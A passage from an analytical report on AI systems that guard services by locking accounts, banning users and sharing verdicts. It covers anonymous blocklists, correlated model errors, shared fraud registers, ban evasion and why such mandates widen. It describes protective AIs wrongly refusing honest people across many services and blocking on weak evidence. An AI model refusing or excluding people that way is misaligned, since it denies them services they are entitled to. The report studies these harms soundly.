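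Simple tokens also cannot replace a blocklist. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft for AI agents that builds on ARC, lets a service set a limit for each agent but not keep a list of agents to refuse. BLAC shows that an anonymous blocklist is possible, but it needs heavier cryptography, and few services have adopted such schemes. Rosenberg notes that few anonymous credentials operate at scale. One that does, which Intel uses to verify its chips, has slowed as its list of revoked chips has grown.

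### One credential per person

A limit of 20 posts a day achieves little if a spammer can collect 1,000 credentials. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one, after a check that involves something offline, such as a passport or an in-person visit. For example, a government could offer one to everyone with a tax number.

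The credential produces a different pseudonym at each service. The forum can recognise the nurse's pseudonym if she tries to open a second account, but cannot match it to her pseudonym at a dating site, even with the issuer's help. If the forum suspends her, she cannot come back with the same credential.

Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that no single one controls who counts as a person online. This weakens the limit slightly, since with five issuers a banned spammer could return four times, but that is still far better than thousands. People might also sell or lend their credentials to bot operators, so the design requires that credentials expire or that holders periodically prove they still have the right to use them.

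### The same burst of spam, handled four ways

Suppose a spammer posts ten advertisements a minute for fake pills on the hospital staff forum from 8 to 9 p.m. The forum's protective AI needs 20 minutes to confirm that this is spam. The spammer tries again every evening for 30 days, always with the same identity, credential or address.

| Response | Advertisements that appear on the first evening | Over 30 days | What the forum learns | Who is stopped |
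|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named account | 200 | 200 | The spammer's name and every post from the account | The account holder |
| Nymble block | 200 | 6,000 | Which later visits that day come from the blocked visitor | The visitor and anyone sharing the address, until midnight |
| BLAC block | 200 | 200 | That some blocked person tried to return | The credential's holder, until the forum removes the entry |
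| Anonymous limit of 20 posts a day | 20 | 600 | That each poster is within the limit | Anyone who wants to post more than 20 times |

The limit does best on the first evening because it takes effect after two minutes, without waiting for the AI, but over a month it does worse than a lasting block because the spammer gets a new allowance every day. Combining the limit with a BLAC block would reduce the total to 20, provided the AI recognises those 20 posts as spam before the next evening. Tsang and colleagues also recommend such a combination because, without a limit, one person could open hundreds of sessions and fill the blocklist.

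Cleaning up is easier with named accounts, because the forum can delete all 200 advertisements at once. Under Nymble, they arrive on four unconnected tickets, so the AI has to recognise each batch by its content.

Suppose the nurse posts the same warning about dangerous staffing levels in 15 discussions, and the AI mistakes it for spam. The daily limit does not affect her. A ban on her named account leaves a record connecting her with a complaint about her employer, and the hospital or a court might later obtain that record. A BLAC block leaves no name to hand over, which may matter more to a whistleblower than keeping her account. But the block still shuts her out of the forum as completely as the named ban would.

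### What anonymity does not solve

An anonymous block still targets a specific person, whereas a token limit applies to everyone. The Nymble and BLAC papers describe sites' ability to block people for any reason as a benefit, because blocked users keep their privacy. That addresses the concern about exposure, but it also makes unfair blocks easier to impose. A site that doesn't know whom it has blocked can't check whether its blocks fall mostly on one group, or even count the people affected.

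Appeals become harder too. Under Nymble, the nurse can find out from her computer that she is on the list, but not which visit put her there. Appeals are easier under BLAC because users can prove that a particular ticket is theirs. She could in principle contest the decision without giving her name, and a reviewer could read the 15 posts and see that they were not advertisements. But if the dispute were about whether she really worked at a hospital, she would have to give up her anonymity to win.

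Adler and colleagues insist that losing a phone, and the credential on it, should not permanently lock a person out of vital services. But if replacements are easy to get, a banned spammer can report a loss and return with a new credential. As a compromise, BLAC proposes giving the person a temporary credential whose uses sites can link, and extending the temporary period for anyone who keeps asking for replacements. An honest but forgetful user would then have less privacy than everyone else.

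People who cannot get a credential are excluded from any service that requires one. About 850 million people have no official identity document. Adler and colleagues also warn that a hostile government could suppress dissent by restricting access to credentials. It could keep its critics from posting by refusing them credentials, and it would not need to know what they had written.

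## What happens when the same AI refuses a person at many services?

When many services rely on the same protective AI, they can all refuse the same person even if nobody intends it. The nurse's hospital, email provider and bank all use the same one, so she can lose all three accounts in an evening because of one unusual login.

Cumulative exclusion is the loss a person suffers when many services refuse them. It can exceed the sum of the losses that each refusal would cause alone. For example, if an AI holds only a woman's card payments, she can read the bank's email about how to release them. If it also locks her mailbox, she can't open that email.

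A person can lose several services at once within one company. When Google suspended a single account, Dunnagan lost email, photos and files together. But someone Google refuses can still open a mailbox elsewhere, unless the other providers use the same AI.

### Why scale changes the moral question

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made an influential argument about such refusals in 2022, focusing mostly on employers and lenders. They first argued that a single arbitrary refusal does not necessarily wrong anyone.

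They called a refusal arbitrary if it does not serve the aims of whoever makes it. An employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, because it will miss good staff, but applicants have no right to an employer that pursues its own interests efficiently. Refusing someone because of her race wrongs her, and so does breaking a promise about how the employer will choose, but arbitrariness is not what makes either one wrong.

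Software can apply the same arbitrary rule everywhere. A model may learn an accidental pattern, for instance because the few graduates of one college in its training data all happened to default on their loans. If one lender uses the model, other graduates of that college can borrow elsewhere. If every lender uses it, they cannot borrow at all. Creel and Hellman's argument then runs roughly as follows:

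1. Losing access to a whole area of life, such as work or credit, is a serious harm.
2. A harm that large needs a justification.
3. An arbitrary rule has none, because it does not even help the companies that use it.
4. A rule that does help them has some justification, but a company's own advantage may not be enough to justify such a wide exclusion.

They concluded that a remedy should make the decisions less uniform, and that this can be done without first finding out which rules are arbitrary. The seriousness of the exclusion depends on how many services refuse the person and what those services provide, so being refused by every bank is worse than being refused by every chess forum.

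Each lender made a choice it was entitled to make, so it isn't clear which of them has to justify the result. It is easier to say who is responsible when one company supplies a protective AI to hundreds of services, because the supplier knows how widely its verdicts apply and can change them.

The claim that a single refusal wrongs nobody is also less convincing in security than in hiring. An employer owes an applicant very little, but a bank that freezes the nurse's deposit is withholding her money, even if no other bank does the same.

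### Ten services and a million innocent people

Sharing a verdict among services changes who suffers from mistakes. In the table's hypothetical example, a million innocent people each apply to ten services, and each service wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them. In the middle row, one person in five gets a single verdict shared by all ten services, and the services judge everyone else independently.

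| How the services decide | Total refusals | People with at least one refusal | People with five or more | People with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 500,000 | 401,000 | 64 | 0 |
| By a shared verdict for one person in five | 500,000 | 331,000 | 10,050 | 10,000 |
| By a shared verdict for everyone | 500,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Suppose ten services each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of innocent people. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse the same innocent person is about one in 10 trillion. About 40 per cent of innocent people are refused at least once, but nearly all of them are refused by only one or two services and can use another. If all ten services share one verdict on each person, only 5 per cent of innocent people are refused, but every service refuses them.

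The average is half a refusal per person in every row. A service that measures only its own error rate will find 5 per cent whichever row applies, so it cannot tell which one describes its customers.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the difference. In their terms, a person experiences systemic failure if every decision-maker they deal with gives them a negative outcome. Outcome homogenization compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by coincidence:

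homogenization = share of people whom every service fails / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

Here *f*₁ is the first service's failure rate, *f*₂ the second's, and so on for all *k* services. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance predicts. If two services each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of people, both would refuse 0.25 per cent by chance. If they always share a verdict, both refuse 5 per cent, and the result is 20. If they share a verdict on one person in five and judge the rest independently, the result is 4.8.

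The ratio measures how concentrated the failures are, but not how many people they affect. For ten services that always share a verdict, it is about 500 billion, only because ten independent services would so rarely all refuse the same person. An owner therefore also needs to count the people whom every service refuses. That count still leaves out someone whom nine services refuse, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that losing most opportunities may be harmful enough to matter.

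### What happened to 3.4 million job applicants

The same research group later tested these ideas on real decisions in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). They obtained the records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers screened applicants with models from one company, pymetrics.

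Applicants to these jobs play 12 or 16 short computer games, which measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scores each applicant and recommends those above a fixed threshold. On average it recommends 58 per cent of applicants, and employers seldom consider the rest.

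Ten per cent of the people who applied to four positions received no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected 42 per cent of its applicants, which was the average, and the decisions had been independent, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected by chance.

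Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 per cent represents about 20 people. The excess does not depend on this small group, because it also appeared among the far larger groups who applied to two, three or four positions. People who find a job may also stop applying, which would leave weaker candidates on average among those who apply ten times. Their rejections would then coincide even if the models had nothing in common.

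A simulation suggests that people are unlikely to be rejected everywhere if they apply widely enough. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran randomly chosen applicants through models for jobs they had never applied for, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 models. Because people do not apply for 495 kinds of job, Bommasani and colleagues also limited each person to a plausible range of positions. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

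They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies' rejections coincided about as often as chance predicts. The comparison is inexact because the jobs and the measure of success were different, but it suggests that the excess at pymetrics came from the shared supplier and not from hiring in general.

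Few applicants faced exactly the same model twice. More often, their applications relied on the same data, because pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Poor results could therefore affect someone's applications for most of a year.

The records do not show who would have been good at the jobs, so some of the total rejections may have been correct. They also come from one supplier with an unusual method. Still, they support the claim that one supplier's models can keep rejecting the same people even when each client has its own model, and they are much better evidence for it than a thought experiment.

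### Does the hiring evidence apply to security?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that employers exclude more people from work by sharing an algorithm. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. One rejection also doesn't have to lead to another, because once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the runner-up is first in line at the next.

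This reply is strong when applied to jobs, because their number is limited. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the result changes if each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. More people would then find work if employers used different algorithms, but only because there would be more jobs to fill.

Security services normally use fixed thresholds. An email provider can give an account to every honest person who asks, and giving the nurse a mailbox doesn't take one from anyone else. The number of people left without any account therefore depends on whether providers share their verdicts. The reply is a much better defense of shared hiring algorithms than of a shared protective AI.

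The two fields also differ in how often they refuse people. When each employer turns away 42 per cent of applicants, some applicants will be rejected everywhere by chance. Ten services that each wrongly refuse 5 per cent or fewer would almost never all refuse the same honest person by chance, so if they do, they are probably relying on the same model, data or list.

Trying more services is also a worse remedy in security than in hiring. A job applicant can send 25 applications without looking dishonest, but someone who tries to open 25 bank accounts in a month looks very much like a fraudster, so each refusal could make the next one more likely.

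If a security supplier gives every customer a separate model but all the models use one stored device fingerprint or behavioural profile, they can still misjudge the same people. Averages can also hide disparities. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants nearly as often as white ones, and the gap was too small to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found a disparity large enough to raise concern in about 11 per cent of them. A supplier of protective AI that published one error rate for all its customers could likewise overlook a bank that refuses one group far too often.

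Hedden and Raghavan also point out that people can find and correct the faults of a single algorithm more easily than those of many interacting ones. If the protective AI wrongly treats every login from the nurse's holiday country as theft, one correction could restore access for everyone it has locked out. If ten companies used different systems with the same fault, each company would have to discover the problem.

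They suggest combining many algorithms into one, which can preserve the benefit of different opinions. If the ten services pooled their independent verdicts and refused only people whom at least six of them would have refused, they would wrongly shut out about 3 people in a million, instead of the 50,000 in the last row of the table. But this works only if the ten verdicts are independent.

### Would different models make different mistakes?

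Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing.

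Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more of their errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. This is more worrying because, as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but make them about the same people.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. The difference shows how much the models' choices overlapped, though some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job and rightly rejected.

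Multiple-choice tests are an imperfect guide to blocking. A service can only let someone in or refuse, so two detectors that are wrong about the same person always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, came closer to measuring this by comparing the errors of ten language models that acted as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The ten judges therefore provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result:

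10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The middle row of the table happens to have almost the same correlation, 0.2. At that level, pooling the ten verdicts barely helps. The services would still wrongly shut out about 10,000 people in a million, because all ten votes are wrong whenever the shared verdict is wrong.

The result depends heavily on how the errors overlap. The same correlation can be far less damaging if some people merely look a little more suspicious than others to every model. Under one common statistical model of that situation, all ten services would refuse about 120 people in a million instead of 10,000. Hossain and colleagues found that errors shared by most judges affect a vote differently from errors concentrated in a small group of judges. An owner who wants to rely on several models should therefore test them on cases with known answers and count how often they all fail on the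 same case.

Using a different type of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge, called a decision model, on grading tasks and finds that their errors are also correlated. Shared training practices might explain this, but so might ambiguous instructions or disagreement among the human graders.

Shared training data is a likely cause in other settings. In 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to make several predictions from German credit records and American census data. Models trained on data from the same people generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on data from different people, though not in every comparison, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. Security companies that train on the same records of past attacks could have this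 problem without knowing it.

The overlap was also larger for individuals than for racial groups. An auditor who checks only whether groups are treated equally could therefore miss someone whom every model misjudges. Results were mixed when the researchers built models on a shared foundation model, a large general model that others adapt to their own tasks. For images, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than those built on the shared one.

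None of these experiments tested account locks or fraud alerts. They make it unsafe to assume that ten protective AIs will give the nurse ten separate chances, but they do not show how many she would have.

### Lists that pass on a refusal

Services can also share a verdict about someone without sharing any AI. Mastercard runs a register called MATCH, which lists businesses whose card-processing contracts a bank has ended for reasons such as fraud or too many disputed payments. Banks check it before they accept a new merchant. An entry lasts five years and names the owners as well as the business, so it still affects owners who start a new company. Mastercard does not verify the entries, and usually only the bank that made an entry can have it removed.

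Cifas, a British non-profit, runs a similar database of suspected fraud for banks, insurers, phone companies and other members. A fraud marker can last six years. Members are supposed to have strong evidence before they add one, and to make their own enquiries before they refuse somebody because of it. But a bank that finds a marker has little reason to take a risk on a stranger, so a single marker can make it very hard to open an account anywhere.

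Email providers use blocklists of IP addresses that have sent spam. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the sender's IP address and can reject the message in a fraction of a second, so a new entry can stop mail to many providers almost at once. The lists identify addresses rather than people, and many entries expire or are removed soon after the spam stops. These are sensible features for any shared list, although they do not help honest people who share a blocked address.

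A register of people needs more care, partly because its entries can multiply. If one bank wrongly reports the nurse and a second refuses her because of it, the second may add its own report. A third bank then finds two reports and may treat them as independent evidence, although both come from the same mistake. A protective AI that uses earlier bans as a warning sign could multiply reports in this way at far more services, and much faster. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) describes a similar process, in which an initial negative judgement leads to a series of others.

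Whoever keeps a list may be responsible for the refusals based on it, even if the list is called advisory. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as the decision itself because lenders relied on it so heavily, and the same reasoning might apply to a list entry that nearly every bank follows.

### The sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court

The experience of several judges in The Hague shows what exclusion from many services is like. During 2025, the US government imposed sanctions on eight judges and three prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. It objected to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The government put these people on a list deliberately, and no AI chose them or mistook them for someone else.

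Sanctions of this kind generally forbid American companies from doing business with the people listed. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it, because of the sanctions. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards and that e-books she had bought had disappeared from her device.

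Some of the refusals came from companies outside the United States. A European bank may have no duty under European law to enforce American sanctions, but it may close a sanctioned customer's account for fear of losing access to dollars or American card networks. Lawyers call it over-compliance when a company refuses more than the law requires. Guillou asked the EU to use its blocking statute, which can forbid European companies to follow certain foreign sanctions.

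The companies that refused the judges sold books, hotel rooms and payment services, and presumably used different software. This variety did not help the judges, because the companies were all responding to the same designation. Using many different AIs would not protect the nurse either, if all of them refused anyone on the same list.

The judges also had advantages the nurse would not have. They knew who had listed them and why, they had an international court behind them, and newspapers reported their case. If a protective AI misjudges someone at a dozen services, that person may get a vague message from each and never discover that the refusals have a common cause.

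### Why services share warnings

When banks decide separately, an honest person whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another, but so can a fraudster whom one bank catches. If each of ten banks has a 90 per cent chance of catching a fraudster, independently of the others, a fraudster who applies to all ten has a 65 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one. If all ten rely on a single verdict with the same accuracy, his chance is 10 per cent.

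Sharing also helps when the first bank discovers the fraud only after losing money. Without a warning, each of the other banks may discover it only after its own customers lose money. Refusing to share would protect innocent people on the list but expose other innocent people to theft.

Whether to share a verdict should therefore depend on what an attacker could do with one success and how much a wrong refusal would harm the person refused. Companies that make DNA to order have a strong case for sharing warnings about dangerous requests, because a malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier, and few people depend on such orders in daily life. The case for sharing refusals is weaker for email accounts, because one more spammer does limited damage, while a person who cannot get an email address anywhere loses access to much else.

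### Varied models and lotteries

Creel and Hellman favoured laws to stop one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. They recognised that such laws might not be enough, because competitors often train on the same data. So they also proposed that a decision-maker keep several models of about equal accuracy and choose one at random for each decision.

If only one of five equally good models would flag the nurse, and ten services each chose a model at random, she could expect about two refusals. The chance that all ten would refuse her would be about one in 10 million. If the ten services had all agreed to use the same one of the five models, that chance would have been one in five. Random choice does not reduce the services' accuracy in this case, but it does not help a person whom all five models misjudge.

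Jain and colleagues defend lotteries more broadly. They argue that when more people deserve a job or a medical treatment than can have one, each should have some chance, and those with stronger claims a better one. In one of their schemes, a decision-maker gives half the places to the strongest candidates and fills the rest by lottery among the next strongest. In a simulation, this made the choices about 2 per cent less valuable to the decision-maker. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by over 20 per cent.

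They do not recommend lotteries everywhere. A criminal court has to decide whether each accusation is true, without comparing the defendant with others, so randomising its verdicts would be unfair. Banning a customer for fraud is more like a trial than like allocating scarce places. The bank has enough accounts for everyone, and an innocent customer should not have to win a draw to get hers back.

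Choosing models at random also helps attackers, because a spammer who can try a thousand times will eventually be assigned a model that fails to detect him. A service can reduce this risk by permanently assigning each person one randomly chosen model, but that fails if the spammer can keep returning under new names. Random choice is therefore better suited to borderline cases at services where one person cannot easily get many identities.

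Services could more safely reach different decisions if they shared evidence instead of verdicts. The hospital's AI might tell the bank that someone had logged in to the nurse's account from a new country at 8 p.m. The bank could check its own records, see that she had bought an airline ticket with her card a month earlier, and leave her payments alone. The hospital would have to reveal more about her than it would in a simple warning. But if the bank learned only that the AI had judged her account stolen, it could do little except repeat the hospital's mistake.

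## Why does a hardening-only mandate tend to widen?

An owner can widen a protective AI's job without deciding to drop the hardening-only limit. A hospital might first have its AI repair software, then lock accounts because thieves with stolen passwords get past the repairs, then warn other services because the thieves move on to them. Such steps are likely because banned users return, offenders look for another way in, the protected system grows, and defenders get more blame for missed attacks than for wrongful blocks.

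### Banned users come back

If opening a new account takes two minutes, a ban achieves little unless the owner can recognise the banned person when they return. The owner therefore has to link accounts by device, payment card, internet address or writing style.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes an extreme case. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. The developers gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

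Anthropic could not identify these users from any single request, because a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks ordinary until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. It therefore built behavioural fingerprints and looked for coordination between accounts. It traced some accounts to individual researchers and shared technical signs of the attacks with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, so honest students may now face more scrutiny because of what the resellers did.

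Under OpenAI's rules, a ban targets the person. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it may include closing the user's other accounts and stopping the user from opening new ones. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account shows why a company would want this and how hard it is to do. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, acknowledged that the company already had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the system had missed the shooter.

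Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, tested how well a program could recognise returning users from their behaviour alone. They studied 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts in which someone opened the second account after the first was banned. The two accounts often had similar usernames, edited the same pages and used similar language. Once the second account misbehaved, the program nearly always ranked the correct earlier account at or near the top of its list of candidates.

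Recognising a returning user early was harder. Given one returning account and one ordinary one, the program would rate the returning one as more suspicious about 85 per cent of the time. The program would still produce many false positives, because the Wikipedia data contained more than 300 ordinary accounts for each known evasion. The study also left out people who came back and behaved well, so it can't show how common they are.

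Niverthi and colleagues also tried to predict which banned users would return at all, with a success rate of 78 per cent on the same measure. Those who returned had typically been active for 18 days before their ban, compared with four hours for other banned users. Such predictions could help moderators, who, according to Reddit's figures, catch only about 10 per cent of evaders. But an owner who punished people more harshly because of a prediction would be punishing them for something they hadn't done.

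### Links to the wrong person

Linking accounts creates a new kind of mistake, because the evidence may connect two different people, such as housemates who share an internet address or couples who share cards. IT之家's *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃*, a Chinese news report, describes an unconfirmed case in which OpenAI closed a ChatGPT subscriber's account in November 2026 over an alleged link to a previously closed account. The subscriber denies ever using another account and says OpenAI rejected an appeal in about an hour.

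Airbnb deliberately extends some bans to people closely associated with a banned user. Vice's *Airbnb Is Banning People Who Are ‘Closely Associated’ With Already-Banned Users* reports that these people can return only if the banned user wins an appeal or if they prove that they aren't closely associated with that user. One of them, Amanda, had used the credit card of her boyfriend, who has a criminal record, according to Engadget's *Airbnb is banning people ‘likely to travel’ with prohibited users*. Airbnb's concern is reasonable, since a banned guest can easily stay in a home that a partner has booked, but the policy also bans people whom Airbnb hasn't accused of anything.

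Owners can sometimes limit repeat abuse without linking accounts to particular people. In early November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). The limit applies to every user, and a large family sharing one computer might run into it. It makes running hundreds of accounts more expensive but does little to stop a banned user who wants one more account.

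### Does hardening only move crime elsewhere?

A thief who finds one door locked may try the next. Criminologists call this displacement, and they have looked for it after places added locks, street lighting, cameras or police patrols. If thieves always moved on, hardening would only move crime around, and anyone who wanted less crime would have to act against the offenders.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that altered places rather than offenders. It found displacement in 26 per cent of 574 observations. In 27 per cent it found the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell at nearby places the measure didn't cover. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gains.

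Benefits can spread because offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends, and because an unfamiliar target takes more effort and carries unknown risks. In a 1984 study by Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright, only 43 per cent of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another opportunity after something prevented a burglary.

Later reviews mostly agree. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* found that displacement was uncommon in larger areas too. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) drew on 17 systematic reviews and found no substantial displacement to nearby areas. It also found that strategies involving police generally had larger effects than changes to the places themselves. There may therefore be a case for acting on offenders even if hardening doesn't displace crime.

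*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by CREST, a British centre for security research, reports that 38 of the 69 studies that looked for displacement found some. That count includes any sign of displacement, however small. Of the 33 studies that looked for diffusion, 30 found it. Many of the studies weren't randomised experiments, so other causes may explain some of the changes.

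Most of this research is about crime moving to another place. Much less is known about offenders who change their methods or recruit different people. CREST reports that after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or supplying access cards. A hospital that keeps outsiders from breaking in might similarly find criminals bribing its staff, which would give it a reason to watch everyone who works there.

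### What happened after chip cards

The evidence from streets and ports may not apply online. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) points out that moving elsewhere is effectively "free" for criminals there. A program can try thousands of websites overnight, while a burglar has to get to know each new street.

Chips, for example, make payment cards difficult to counterfeit, and fraud in shops became much harder in many countries that adopted them. The Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, reports that fraudsters shifted to purchases made without the physical card, such as those online. The United States introduced chip cards in 2015, and *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) found that the rate of remote fraud on debit cards was still rising between 2021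 and 2023.

American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?* disputes that chip cards caused the increase, because shopping was moving online anyway. More online shopping would explain a larger fraud total, but not, by itself, why a larger share of remote spending was fraudulent. New methods, such as taking over customers' accounts, may explain part of the rise.

British banks added another general measure, asking customers for a one-time passcode as a routine check or when an online purchase looked risky. Which?, a consumer organisation, reports that passcodes deterred fraudsters only briefly. Cases of remote card fraud rose by 13 per cent in 2025 to a record 3.2 million. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reports that criminals now get the passcodes by deceiving customers. Losses rose by only 3 per cent, to £423.5 million, so the average loss per case fell.

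When hardening closes the technical routes, more of the remaining attacks depend on deceiving people or misusing real accounts. A bank can respond to such deception by delaying everyone's payments, or by judging whether a particular customer's payment looks wrong. This displacement is therefore a weak reason to think hardening fails, but it helps explain why owners add measures aimed at particular people.

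### When "our own systems" cover most of a person's life

Suppose a protective AI guards one of the 200 shops in a town. If it wrongly bans a customer, she can go to another shop. If the same AI later guards a payment network that 180 of the shops depend on, a ban stops her from paying at any of those shops. This can happen even if the AI's instructions have not changed and it still acts only on systems that its owner controls.

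This kind of growth happens for sensible reasons. A payment network can detect fraud that no single shop can see, and small shops can't afford much protection of their own. Limiting the AI to hardening doesn't slow the growth, because that limit restricts what the AI may do to other people's systems but not how much its owner may own.

Identity systems could cover even more of a person's life. If people needed the same login to file taxes, renew a driving licence and claim benefits, one mistaken account lock could keep the nurse from doing all three.

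A service can also become more important to someone without adding customers. After OpenAI closed a number of accounts in November 2026, some users complained that they had lost notes and diaries stored in ChatGPT, according to IT之家. 机器之心 also mentions unfinished projects and work for clients. A few years earlier, most banned users would probably have lost little more than access to a chatbot.

These pressures reinforce one another. An honest person who is banned by mistake and loses years of work has a strong reason to open another account. If she does, the AI can correctly classify her as evading a ban, and the original mistake becomes harder to correct because she has now broken a rule.

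### Who pays for each kind of mistake?

A missed attack leaves victims, who can often point to the warning the defender ignored. By September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 American lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as well as one from British Columbia. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the province wants the company to pay for a new school, among other damages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

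OpenAI had defended its high threshold for calling the police. But in her letter, sent 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, since a user might be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account it banned in 2025 without telling the police. She dated some of these changes to several months earlier, so the blame after the shooting can't explain all of them.

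Wrongful blocks and reports attract less attention than missed attacks, partly because the people affected may not know what the company suspected or be able to prove it was wrong. This gives defenders a reason to block and report people on weaker evidence, even when nobody asks them to.

Banks have a similar incentive that is easier to measure. In 2025 British banks repaid 88 per cent of customers who had been tricked into sending money to scammers, at a cost of £173 million, according to Computer Weekly. Refunds protect victims, but they also make it expensive for a bank to let a suspicious payment through.

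Suppose a customer wants to send £500, which the bank must refund if the payment turns out to be a scam. If the bank blocks an honest payment, the resulting phone call costs the bank £3 and the customer £20 in time and trouble. If *p* is the chance of a scam, blocking the payment saves the bank money when

*p* × 500 > (1 − *p*) × 3

The bank should then block every payment with more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of being a scam. If it also counted the customer's £20, the cost of blocking a genuine payment would rise from £3 to £23, and it should block only above about 4.4 per cent. Between those two thresholds, blocking a payment benefits the bank but is worse on the whole than letting it through. For a £10,000 payment, the higher threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent, so blocking on weak evidence can be right when a customer might lose her savings.

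Wrongful blocks harm the owner too, because annoyed customers complain and sometimes leave. Google restored Dunnagan's account within a day of a post that millions of people saw. Such pressure is weaker when the blocked person has no audience or when customers can't easily replace the service.

### Could better patching reverse the trend?

AI could also reduce the need to judge people. Owners use many person-specific measures because a general safeguard is missing or late. If an AI could repair flaws within hours, and every employee had a security key, a company could need less monitoring and fewer behavioural profiles. Chip cards have had a similar effect in shops, where cashiers have less reason to suspect that a customer's card is a copy.

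Better patching could also limit displacement. If maintainers fix a widely used program and everyone installs the new version, an attacker who fails at one hospital can't use the same flaw at the next.

Glasswing shows that this may take time, because AI has so far made flaws much easier to find than to get fixed. Patching also does little about people who misuse a service without breaking into it. The developers that Anthropic accused didn't need a software flaw, because they could send requests through accounts like anyone else. Most spammers don't need one either. Better patching will therefore probably do the most to reduce measures aimed at specific people where intrusion is the main threat, as in a power grid, and the least at services that accept almost anyone, such as email.

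### How to tell which trend is winning

Totals alone aren't enough. The rise in Anthropic's bans, for instance, may partly reflect spammers opening more accounts. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. It plans regular reports from early 2027. Owners could make the trend much clearer by publishing a few figures every year:

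- the number of locks, bans and refused payments per 1,000 users;
- the time between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of a fix;
- the share of successful attacks that began with a software flaw, and the share that began with a stolen login or a deceived person;
- the share of bans based on a link to another account, and how many of these a reviewer finds mistaken in a random sample.

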